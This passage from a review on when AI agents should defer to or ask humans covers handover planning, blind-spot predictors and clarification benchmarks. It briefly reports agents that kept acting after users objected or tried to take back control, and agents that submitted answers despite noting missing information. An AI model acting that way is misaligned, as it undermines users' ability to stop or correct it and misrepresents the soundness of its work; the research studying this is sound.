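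*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible substitute can fail. The paper's system chooses an expert and decides whether to buy advice for that expert. In one example, the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The lowest-cost choice is the first expert without advice. But a substitute that multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the advice gives the experts scores of 0.60 and 0.40, and the system picks the second, which costs more. This happens because the first expert's cost with advice counts against it, even though the system would never buy that advice.

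In Montreuil and colleagues' setting, advice is worth buying when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same condition for consulting an expert about a numerical prediction, with squared error as the loss.

Training can also require many expert answers, since standard methods query every expert on every example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consult at most one expert per training example. Their method keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the data, and is most likely to consult an expert on examples where those rules disagree most about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. The method does not limit how often the trained system defers.

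### Predicting whether help would help

The one-step rule depends on the difference between p and h, so two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different decisions. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for small language models doing simulated household tasks through text commands. A monitor could let the model continue, bring in an expert to finish the task, or quit. To see what each option would have earned, the team replayed each attempt to the same point and ran every option from there, which can't be done on a real road.

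When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, bringing in the expert was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. These two kinds of cases were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Better calibration did not help, because rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged. In one test, rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

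Changing the training labels did help. With the same features and learning algorithm, the team trained the monitor to predict how well the expert's intervention would turn out instead of whether the model would fail. The average shortfall from the best available option fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with the larger model GPT-5.4 as the expert, a monitor trained on intervention outcomes called in the expert on 35% of tasks, and 45% of tasks succeeded. The monitor based on failure risk called in the expert on 48%, and 37% succeeded. Calling in the expert on every task gave a 40% success rate.

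The live result does not show how much of the gain came from better-timed help and how much from quitting hopeless tasks sooner. Gains were also small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the available intervention was having the model check its own answer.

A helper can also spoil an action that was right. Let a be the share of the agent's errors that the helper would fix, and b the share of its acceptable actions that the helper would replace with unacceptable ones. Then

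p − h = pa − (1 − p)b.

If a helper fixes 20% of an agent's errors and spoils 10% of its good actions, asking for help reduces errors on average only when the agent's chance of error is above one third, even if asking takes no time or resources. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports this pattern for language models that interrupt an agent with criticism during a task. Intervention consistently lowered performance where the agent usually succeeded, and raised it by about 1 to 3 percentage points where the agent usually failed, even with an ideal critic. The paper recommends running a small pilot to measure how often the critic fixes errors and how often it spoils good actions before deploying such a system.

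### When one decision follows another

A car makes many decisions about the same van, and their risks are not independent. Suppose it follows the van for 20 steps, with a 2% risk of error at each. The van either is an ambulance for all 20 steps or is not, so the chance of at least one error is still 2%. Treating the risks as independent would wrongly give 33%.

Calibrated risks for single steps are not enough to calculate the risk of a whole course of action. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 0.25 chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 0.5 if they need the same side of the coin and 0 if they need opposite sides.

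The threshold for starting to ask also depends on how many answers the car needs. If it needs a separate answer at each of the 20 steps, and the helper's error rate over the whole stretch is still 1%, the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.01 + 40/100 = 0.41. If one answer covers all 20 steps, the threshold stays at 0.03.

Waiting can be better than asking immediately if the agent can still ask later. Suppose the risk is 5%, the loss is 100, and asking carries a penalty of 3, as before. The one-step rule favours asking, because acting alone has an expected loss of 5. But suppose that one second later the car can identify 80% of such vans as harmless from the surrounding traffic, leaving a risk of 25% for the others. If it waits and asks only about those, its expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

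Waiting is less attractive when the damage may be irreversible. If f is the probability that help for a real ambulance will come too late after the wait, waiting adds 5f to the expected loss. Once f exceeds about 48%, asking at once has the lower expected loss. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent may be equally likely to make either mistake, but only the second has to be prevented in advance.

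The full rule therefore compares total losses from the present step onwards, including those from later queries. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez built such a comparison for medical treatment in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021). At each step, their system estimates whether deferring to a clinician now would lead to a better outcome than waiting until the next step. It uses a model of how decisions affect later events, and it can defer early when its own treatment could do long-term harm. Errors in the model can make it defer too early or too late.

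Many systems use the simpler method of fixing the number of queries. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small language model pass individual decisions to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty crossed a threshold. They set the threshold so that this would have happened about five times per task when the small model ran alone on 100 practice tasks. Like the 2020 system, this method does not account for the loss from an error.

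On simulated household tasks, the best version handed about 15% of decisions to the large model and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the large model alone. Handing over decisions at random, with the same target of five per task, gave 77%. This suggests that choosing when to ask added about four percentage points, with a margin of error of a few points. The agent mostly asked late in the task, after it had already gone off course. Each intervention by the large model also changed how uncertain the small one was afterwards, so the number of queries drifted slightly from the target.

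Under a fixed query budget, using a query now means giving up the benefit of using it later. Suppose an agent has one query left, a mistake causes a loss of 100, and the helper errs 1% of the time. If the agent expects to reach a step with a 10% risk of a mistake, asking there would reduce the expected loss by 9, so it should ask now only if the current risk is above 10%. At the last step, it can't save the query for later, so any risk above 1% justifies asking. The best threshold therefore depends on how many queries and steps remain, but ReDAct uses the same threshold throughout.

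DeSalvo and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Reid and colleagues that learns when to consult a single expert under a budget constraint. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring depends on the current state. Its system learns during operation from human feedback, which arrives late and only for the cases it deferred. Errors in such a system can persist. If it overestimates its accuracy on white vans, it stops deferring those cases and no longer receives the feedback that would show some of them are ambulances.

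## Handing control to a human who also makes errors

The asking rule needs the helper's chance of error in the present situation, which can differ greatly from the helper's average. A driver who errs in 1% of situations overall may err in 30% of those beside a large truck. If a car hands over control beside a truck because the driver is reliable on average, the driver may be much more likely to err than the car.

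*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human always acts correctly and trains two blind-spot predictors, one for the agent and one for the human. At each step, the agent or the human takes control, whichever has the lower predicted risk.

The 2019 method also assumes a different cause of blind spots. In the 2018 and 2020 games, the agent had no feature for the type of fruit or pipe. In the 2019 method, the car's sensors can distinguish ambulances, but its policy ignores that information because it never affected the reward in a simulator without ambulances. Ramakrishnan calls this selective attention in *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* and applies the idea to people as well. A predictor that uses the ignored features can tell an ambulance from a van, so it doesn't have to flag every large white vehicle.

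If the information is available, the car could in principle learn to drive correctly around ambulances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose handover instead because learning the right action can take much more data than learning where the current action fails.

### Learning two sets of blind spots

The real world contains both large trucks and ambulances, and the method combines data from two settings that each lack one of them. The simulator contains trucks but no ambulances, and the agent drives optimally there. The human demonstrations come from roads with ambulances but no large trucks, where the human is comfortable driving.

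The system first looks for features that the human uses but the agent ignored. It trains a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, to predict the human's actions, and drops every feature with a weight of zero. It then removes any remaining ignored feature if the predictions are just as accurate without it. For example, a camera-based car detector adds nothing if the agent already gets the distance to the car ahead from a proximity sensor. The ignored features that are left are the "missing features".

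The system then labels situations as safe or as blind spots. The simulator has no human to observe, so the system uses the logistic regression to predict what the human would do. It then uses the agent's own estimates of long-run reward to calculate how much worse that action would be than the agent's. In the demonstrations, it compares the human's action with the agent's and checks whether a missing feature, such as a nearby ambulance, is present.

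| Source | What the system finds | Label for the agent | Label for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The human's predicted action is about as good as the agent's | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | The human's predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstrations | Both choose the same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | They differ, and a missing feature is present | Blind spot | Safe |
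| Demonstrations | They differ, and no missing feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

The last row covers random errors unrelated to ambulances or trucks. These errors are not blind spots, but the label trains the system to prefer the agent where neither the agent nor the human has a known weakness.

These labels depend on an accurate list of missing features. If the list leaves out ambulances, every disagreement near an ambulance counts as a human error, and the agent keeps control where it errs. The labels also assume that the human is right whenever a missing feature is present, so a driver who panics at the sight of an ambulance would produce a blind-spot label for the agent.

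The system then has to estimate how common each kind of blind spot is. Simulated data is plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so simply pooling them would make human blind spots look far too common. Let u be the share of simulated situations with a blind-spot label for the human, and v the share of demonstrated situations with one for the agent. Write α_h, α_a and α_n for the shares of the real world where the human has a blind spot, the agent has one, and neither has one. The team assume that

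u = α_h / (α_h + α_n), v = α_a / (α_a + α_n) and α_a + α_h + α_n = 1.

If u and v are both 20%, each kind of blind spot is a quarter as common as situations that both can handle. About 17% of situations are then blind spots for the human, 17% for the agent and 67% for neither.

Finally, the system repeats examples until the training data match these shares, and trains a random forest for each predictor. This should distort the scores less than the equal balancing in the 2020 system, if the estimated shares are right. The agent's forest returns p_a and the human's returns p_h. The agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h, and otherwise the human acts.

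### Results in two simulations

In both experiments the "human" was a second software agent, trained in the demonstration world.

The new version of Catcher has fruit of different sizes and colours. The agent trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it learned to ignore size. The simulated human saw only blue fruit, some large and some small. In the combined world, the agent had blind spots for large blue fruit and the human for small red fruit.

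The other test used a three-lane highway with cars, trucks and ambulances, where the driver could stay in lane or move left or right. The agent had blind spots near ambulances, and the human had them near trucks.

The team compared their system with the agent alone, the human alone and a trained handover policy. That policy learned by trial and error in the "real" world whether the agent or the human should act in each state. It had access to rewards that the two predictors lacked, so the team used it to estimate the best possible result.

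In both simulations, the predictors earned nearly as much reward as the trained handover policy, and much more than either the agent or the human alone. They also left the agent in control more often than the trained policy did. This held when the researchers varied the agent's share of the blind spots while keeping the combined total for agent and human fixed.

On the highway, rewards fell as agent blind spots became more common, even with the trained policy. When too many ambulances were nearby, sometimes neither the agent nor the human had a safe action, so a correct prediction could not help.

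### How tree colour can decide who drives

The highway also had trees, which were green in the simulator but red in the demonstrations and the "real" world. Their colour did not affect which action was best. When the team skipped the feature-selection step, the system always gave the human control and received only as much reward as the human did alone.

The labelling rules may explain this. If red trees count as a missing feature, every demonstrated situation has a missing feature, so every disagreement is labelled as the agent's blind spot rather than the human's. The human's blind-spot labels then all come from the simulator, where the trees are green. On a highway lined with red trees, p_a is above p_h nearly everywhere, and the rule gives the human control however small the difference is.

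A method that flags anything unfamiliar would have the same problem, since every real scene differs from the simulator in some way. The selection step avoids this by keeping only features that help predict what the human does, but it needs enough demonstrations to work. In both simulations, the reward rose with more demonstrations and eventually matched that of the trained handover policy.

### What random human errors did

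In another highway test, the team made the simulated human take random wrong actions outside its blind spots as well. These errors fully affect the human-only policy but not the agent-only policy, in which the human never drives. The system with two predictors did worse as the human made more errors, but it held up better than the policies it was compared with and gave the agent more control.

It even beat the trained handover policy, which was "optimal" only for the human it had trained with. That human made no random errors, so the policy kept handing over too readily.

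Ramakrishnan and colleagues give an example of why the labels for random errors matter. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time in situations that the agent handles perfectly. A system that ignores these errors might give the human and the agent control half the time each, causing errors on 10% of steps. Always giving the agent control would avoid these errors.

### Problems with picking the lower risk

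The rule p_a ≤ p_h is the earlier asking rule with the loss from involving the human set to zero. Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 and a handover causes a loss of 2 through attention and disruption. If p_a is 0.031 and p_h is 0.030, handing over for one step reduces the expected loss from errors by 0.1 but adds a loss of 2. In a forest of 100 trees that each cast one vote, a single tree changes the score by 0.01, which is ten times the difference between p_a and p_h here.

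A small difference can justify a handover if it lasts. The loss from switching occurs once, while the benefit builds up for as long as the human drives. If the difference of 0.001 holds for more than 20 steps and the risks at each step are independent, the total benefit exceeds 2. The 2019 rule compares the two scores separately at each step, so it doesn't account for how long a difference will last.

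The rule also doesn't depend on who is currently driving. If p_h stays at 0.031 while p_a alternates between 0.030 and 0.032, control switches at every step. A simple remedy is to require a margin, so that the agent hands over control only when its risk is clearly higher than the human's and takes it back only when its risk is clearly lower. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) studies both when the agent should regain control and how closely the human should check its work. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that other schemes are possible, such as minimising handovers, and chose a simple one to test the predictors.

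The comparison also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the human's typical mistake beside a truck is ten times as harmful as the agent's mistake near an ambulance, the comparison needs to weight each risk of error by the harm it would cause.

A more serious gap is the joint blind spot, where both the agent and the human are likely to err. When p_a is 0.91 and p_h is 0.90, the rule hands control to a human who will probably make a mistake. The team state that they do not handle this case, and their equations do not allow any part of the world to be a joint blind spot. An obvious candidate in the highway simulation is an ambulance in one lane and a truck in the next. The simulator has no ambulances and the demonstrations have no large trucks, so neither predictor would have a training example with both.

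The human's errors matter more when their blind spots overlap with the agent's. If each has blind spots in 10% of situations, and these are independent, both have blind spots in 1% of situations. For a self-driving car, heavy fog could make the overlap much larger because it impairs both cameras and eyes. Where the blind spots overlap, the car needs another option, such as slowing down or pulling over.

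### A handover takes time and can fail

In the 2019 simulations, control passes instantly. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, explains why it often can't. People need time to switch activities, and how much depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. For instance, drivers who don't scan a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. People may also respond late, do the wrong thing or not respond at all.

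*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) therefore treats the handover as a planning problem. The car in this paper can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and has to pass control to the driver before it reaches any other road. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) sets out the full model.

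The car has a limited number of seconds to complete the handover. Each second, it can send a message, stay silent or abort. Messages annoy the driver, so each one carries a penalty. A blinking light is less annoying than a continuous alarm but also less effective. The chance that the driver takes over depends on the driver's state, the last message and the time since the car sent it.

The car can't observe the driver's state directly. It has a noisy sensor, such as an eye tracker, and keeps a probability for each possible state. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the driver is attentive. The sensor reports "eyes on the road" 90% of the time for an attentive driver and 20% of the time for a distracted one. After one such report, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to

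0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

The best message depends on this probability and on the time left. Suppose a driver takes over in any given second with probability 0.3 if a light is blinking and 0.6 if an alarm is sounding. Within five seconds, the driver takes over 83% of the time with the light and 99% of the time with the alarm. Three seconds of light followed by two of alarm work about 95% of the time, and many drivers take over before the alarm starts. Wray and colleagues likewise describe a car that makes its requests increasingly insistent.

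If the driver still hasn't taken over when time runs out, the car aborts the handover and pulls over. The model heavily penalizes aborting early, and it applies the same penalty at every step after the deadline if the car has neither handed over control nor aborted. Aborting at the deadline has no penalty, so the best policy is to keep trying to hand over until then and pull over only if that fails.

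### From one handover to a whole route

The chance of a successful handover also affects which road the car should take. A longer stretch of well-mapped road gives the driver more time to respond before it ends. In the two-level model, a route planner chooses the next road and who should drive on it, and a separate handover planner chooses the messages. The route planner needs only the chances that a handover will succeed, fail or end with the car at the roadside, which it gets from repeated simulations of the handover planner.

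This split keeps the problem manageable. For Pittsburgh, the smallest of the ten cities Wray tested, planning the route and every message together would multiply the number of states by 387, to about 76,000.

The tests used real road maps of ten cities and a simulated driver, and treated main roads as suitable for autonomous driving. Without a driver, the car could reach its destination in only three cities. With a driver, it got there in all ten, and the share of the time it could have driven itself that it actually did ranged from 0% in Seattle to 95% in Boston. Total travel time over the ten trips was about 8% longer than with the human driving all the way, but the Chicago trip took 142 seconds instead of 99.

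These results concern reachability and speed, since the planner's objective was based on travel time alone. They don't show how well real people would take over. Wray also ran the handover model in a driving simulator, where a person was reading when the car asked them to take control, but left full experiments with people to later work.

### What happens if nobody responds

Zilberstein asks whether a system can cope when a human doesn't respond in time. He calls a situation a dead end if the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help, and a live state otherwise. A Mars rover that runs out of power and can't recharge is at a dead end, while one that stops, keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions is in a live state. A "strong" system always stays in a safe state under a given model of human behaviour, and that model should include delays and mistakes.

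Wray proves that the car in the two-level model is strong, meaning that the best policy always aborts before a failed handover could leave the car driving itself on a road it can't handle. But the proof assumes that the car can always pull over safely. On a narrow bridge or in the middle lane of a busy motorway, it may have nowhere safe to stop.

The model also assumes that the human can drive on every road, so the driver may be slow to take over but has no blind spots afterwards. The 2019 method instead allows for human errors but assumes that every handover works immediately. On a real road, both problems can occur together.

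A calculation that combines them shows when a handover is worth attempting. Let q be the chance that it succeeds in time, k its cost, L the loss from an error and S the loss from pulling over. If the car drives safely during the attempt and pulls over when it fails, the expected loss is

k + q × p_h × L + (1 − q) × S.

Suppose the car is approaching a situation in which its risk of error is 50%. Let L be 100, k be 2, q be 0.9 and S be 20. Carrying on has an expected loss of 50, and pulling over without trying to hand over has a loss of 20. If the driver's risk is 5%, attempting a handover has an expected loss of 2 + 4.5 + 2 = 8.5, so it is the best option. If a truck raises the driver's risk to 40%, the expected loss of attempting a handover rises to 2 + 36 + 2 = 40, and the car should pull over straight away. The 2019 rule would hand over in both cases because the driver's risk is lower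 than the car's.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) studies a human who tries to take over from a machine without being asked. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the machine stays in control. Trying is worthwhile if the expected benefit of human control is greater than k/q, where k is the cost of an attempt. With a cost of 2 and a success rate of one half, the benefit has to exceed 4. An alert operator, who is more likely to succeed, should therefore step in for smaller benefits than a tired one.

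In a simulation of a drone holding its altitude, this approach had a lower total cost than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. The success rate is a simplified summary of human behaviour, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating it on real operators to future work.

Regulators already plan for drivers who don't respond. Automated lane keeping systems steer, accelerate and brake without the driver on motorway-type roads (UK Vehicle Certification Agency, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). United Nations Regulation No. 157 (2020), which sets the international rules for these systems, has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It requires any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else to switch off as soon as the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond adequately,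 the car must be able to come to a stop. This requirement is weaker than the one in Wray's model, since a car can stop without reaching the roadside.

Handovers sometimes fail because of the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in people's interactions with AI agents. In 42 of them, someone had recognised the problem, but an attempt to stop the agent or transfer control did not restore human control. In 25 of these, the agent received the user's objection but continued or escalated its mistaken actions.

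## Asking a question while keeping control

A driver who takes over from a car may be worse than the car at judging large trucks. If the car only asks "Is that an ambulance?", it keeps control and can combine the driver's answer with things it measures better than the driver, such as the distance to a truck in the next lane. Learning to defer, by contrast, gives each case to either the machine or the human, so whoever decides does so without the other's information.

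### When each side knows half the answer

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show how much this can matter with an artificial example from an emergency room. The software sees a feature x₁, based on a patient's vital signs. A doctor sees x₂, based on what the patient says about their medical history. Each feature is 0 or 1, and each of the four equally likely combinations has its own correct label:

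| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | Label 0 | Label 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | Label 1 | Label 3 |

When x₁ is 0, the software can narrow the label to 0 or 2 but has to guess which, so it is right half the time. When x₂ is 0, the doctor has to guess between 0 and 1 and is also right half the time. If both guess at random, any rule for choosing between them is right 50% of the time. Even choosing with hindsight would be right only 75% of the time, because both are wrong a quarter of the time. But if the doctor reports x₂ instead of a label, the software can read the correct label off the table every time.

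The 50% limit depends on the doctor guessing at random. If the doctor always guessed as though x₁ were 0, the software could defer whenever x₁ was 0 and reach 75%, still well short of 100%.

In the one-step asking rule, h was the chance that the helper's answer is wrong. When the software keeps the decision, h becomes the chance that the software is wrong after receiving the answer. In the example, the software's own error rate p is 0.5, and h is 0.5 if it defers to the helper but 0 if it asks for x₂ and decides itself. Asking for x₂ is therefore worth a fee of up to half the loss from an error, while deferring is not worth any fee.

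Pugnana and colleagues train one model without expert input and one with it. The system asks the expert when the second model's expected loss is lower than the first's by more than a threshold. If it can ask in only 10% of cases, the best threshold selects those where the expert's input is expected to help most.

In a test with simulated data, the software had two of four relevant features and a simulated expert had the other two. When the software could ask in more than half of the cases, it was clearly more accurate than a system that learned to defer. In a second test, the software had to predict from chest X-rays whether patients were healthy. At least three physicians had checked each of the roughly 4,400 images for four conditions. Receiving only a simulated physician's verdict of "healthy" or "not healthy" gave the software no advantage over learning to defer. Receiving the share of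 physicians who reported each condition improved its accuracy by up to about 5%, with expert input on 90% of images.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence for asking than the artificial example is. The richer answer pooled several physicians' opinions, while the bare verdict simulated one physician's, so some of the gain may come from the extra opinions. The physicians also looked at the same image as the software, so they were not supplying a missing feature. The system outperformed both the physicians alone and the software alone only when it asked about at least 95% of images.

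### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

An agent that keeps control can also use answers that are wrong in a predictable way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are exactly 3 degrees too high, while the agent's own are off by 2 degrees. Under squared error, the model's forecast has a loss of 9 and the agent's own has a loss of 4, so a system that has to adopt answers unchanged would never ask. An agent that keeps control can subtract 3 degrees from the forecast, which reduces the loss to 0, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 4.

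The agent has to learn this correction from the answers it requests. Its early corrections are poor and can make a useful expert look useless. If the agent then stops asking, it never gets the data it needs to improve the correction. The paper's method therefore favours experts whose corrected answers could still be good.

The method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that adopt answers unchanged. On the four test data sets, three of them based on weather records, its cost was about 2% to 7% lower than the best rival's. Most of this advantage seems to come from the corrections, because another rule for choosing when to ask did equally well on three of the four data sets once it used the same corrections. When the team raised the fee fifty-fold on one data set, the agent went from asking in 96% of cases to asking in 0.1%.

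In these tests, the agent always learned the true outcome, even when it had not asked. A car that passes a white van and never finds out whether it was an ambulance cannot learn to correct its helper this way.

### What a question is worth

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information:

value of asking = (expected loss of the best action now) − (expected loss after the answer) − (price of the question).

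*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that this value can be positive only if the answer changes the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

In the earlier retraining example, driving past an ambulance had a loss of 50 in one case and 500 in the other. The car's best choice without help had an expected loss of 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so a reliable answer is worth at most those amounts. Making the error ten times as harmful less than doubles the value of the answer, because the car can pull over for every white van without asking. Under the one-step rule, the answer would be worth 5 in the second case, because the rule compares asking only with the car's fixed policy of driving on.

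*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that estimates this value before each question. The paper criticises a common alternative that scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. A question about where the van is going could score highly by that measure even though the answer wouldn't affect how the car should drive.

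### A household robot that asks before it helps

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the choice between asking and acting to a simulated household robot that helps people over several days. Every hour, the robot observes what a person is doing, infers what they intend, and works out which task to help with. It can ask about the intention, the task or both, up to a daily limit.

One version of the robot asks when

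P(Ask) > c_ask / c_err,

where c_ask is the price of interrupting and c_err is the price of acting wrongly. If these are 2 and 100, the threshold is 0.02. There is no term for the human's errors because the simulated human always answers correctly.

This looks like the one-step rule, but P(Ask) is not the chance of an error. It comes from a classifier whose training already takes both prices into account. If p is the chance of an error and q is the classifier's value for P(Ask), the expected training loss is

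c_err × p × (1 − q) + c_ask × q.

This is lowest at q = 1 if p is above c_ask/c_err, and at q = 0 if p is below it. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore output only 0 or 1 and make the right choice at any threshold. A real classifier also outputs values between 0 and 1, and for these the low threshold makes the robot more likely to ask.

The main version learns by reinforcement learning. The robot receives 1 for acting alone correctly and −1 for acting alone wrongly. If c is the penalty for asking, it receives 1 − c for a necessary question and −c for an unnecessary one. For a single decision, if p is the chance that the robot would be wrong acting alone, acting alone has an expected reward of 1 − 2p and asking has p − c. Asking is therefore better only if p is above (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty, p must exceed one third, because a robot that asks unnecessarily gets no reward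 for the correct help it then gives.

He and colleagues compared these versions with a robot that never asks and with several in which a language model decides from a prompt, without training on when to ask. Across ten simulated people and five homes, robots that could ask were generally better at inferring intentions and tasks, especially when tasks were more open-ended. A prompted robot given two worked examples was highly accurate but asked more than any other. The two trained versions were also accurate and asked less, often starting with many questions and asking fewer as they learned a person's habits.

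The team's measure of efficiency divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks a question every other step needs 90% accuracy to match it. The measure gives every question the same weight and does not account for how much harm an error does.

When the robot asks about a task, the simulated human names both the task and the object, so the question is close to asking for an action. The experiment therefore shows more about when a robot should ask than about how it can combine an answer with its own knowledge.

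### Coding agents that ask or assume

An agent built on a language model can ask about anything it can put into words, but it often guesses instead. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured necessary information in 300 programming and database tasks, leaving three to five gaps in each. Agents could ask a simulated human about the gaps. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, both with complete information and when they had to ask for it, and the share of gaps their questions resolved.

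| Model | Database: complete | Database: must ask | Gaps resolved | Programming: complete | Programming: must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |

The drop is so large partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps resolves all four only 14% of the time. The team also left out tasks that agents could pass by guessing, so the drop in everyday work is probably smaller.

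Some agents recognise that something is missing and carry on anyway. In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to stay aligned with the task, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced task descriptions with a meaningless placeholder and found that some agents noted that information was missing but acted anyway. A threshold on the agent's stated confidence may not help much, since Lin and colleagues found that it was not consistently better than a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken.

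Using a separate agent to look for gaps in the instructions can help. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on programming tasks with incomplete instructions. The system with a separate agent solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that both looked for gaps and wrote the code.

Another method generates several programs from the same instructions and asks about points where they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) found that this leads to many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves miss necessary ones. Its system checks whether each possible question is relevant and still unanswered, and it balanced the two errors best when every method could ask up to five questions. Comparing programs, like comparing the members of an ensemble, misses any wrong assumption that they all share.

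Choosing questions better can also reduce how many an agent needs to ask. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 7% to 39% higher coverage of ambiguous tasks than strong alternatives, with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these two values alone, the expected reward for a question is positive if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

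### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot may know exactly what its actions will do but not whether its user would object. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile.

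The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. If the robot already has a safe route, an answer may help it find a better one, and a badly chosen question can't make the robot unsafe.

The robot first drops features that no best route would ever change, whatever the user allows. From the rest, it chooses the question with the smallest possible regret. Regret here means how much worse the robot does than if it had asked the best alternative question. Suppose it has four routes and can ask once, about two carpets:

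| Route | Carpets it would dirty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 4 minutes |
| B | 1 | 5 minutes |
| C | 3 | 6 minutes |
| D | None | 12 minutes |

- **Carpets 1 and 2:** In the worst case, the user would allow only carpet 3. The robot takes 12 minutes when another question would have led to a 6-minute route, so the regret is 6.
- **Carpets 2 and 3:** In the worst case, the user would allow 1 and 2 but not 3. The robot takes 12 minutes instead of 4, so the regret is 8.
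- **Carpets 1 and 3:** In the worst case, the user would allow 1 and 2. The robot takes route B instead of A, so the regret is only 1.

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3, even though its fastest route crosses 1 and 2. Zhang, Durfee and Singh give a similar example in which a simpler method picks the wrong pair because it asks about the carpets on the fastest route.

In tests on 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each, the algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible regret, and did so faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over the simpler method was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

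A robot that minimises the worst case doesn't need to estimate what the user is likely to allow, but it may use its question to ask for a permission the user would almost never give.

Sometimes every route would change something the robot isn't sure it is allowed to change, so it starts with no plan it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, presents a method for this case that asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

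### When the agent doesn't know what to ask

The robot with the carpets has a complete model of its surroundings and lacks only the user's permission. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot whose model doesn't include the fact that pushing a box across a rug dirties the rug. That robot has no reason to ask about the rug, just as a car with no concept of an ambulance has no reason to ask about one.

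A blind-spot predictor partly solves this problem because it can flag the vehicle without identifying what information the car is missing. The car could then ask an open question, such as "Is there anything I should know about this vehicle?" But if the car's policy has no input for the type of vehicle, the answer "It's an ambulance" won't affect what the car does. The helper would have to say "pull over", so the car would again be asking for an action.

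Language models can use almost any answer, but they still have to find the gap. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task and ask questions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The simulated human answered only questions about a recorded gap and called all others irrelevant, so it never offered information that the agent hadn't asked for.

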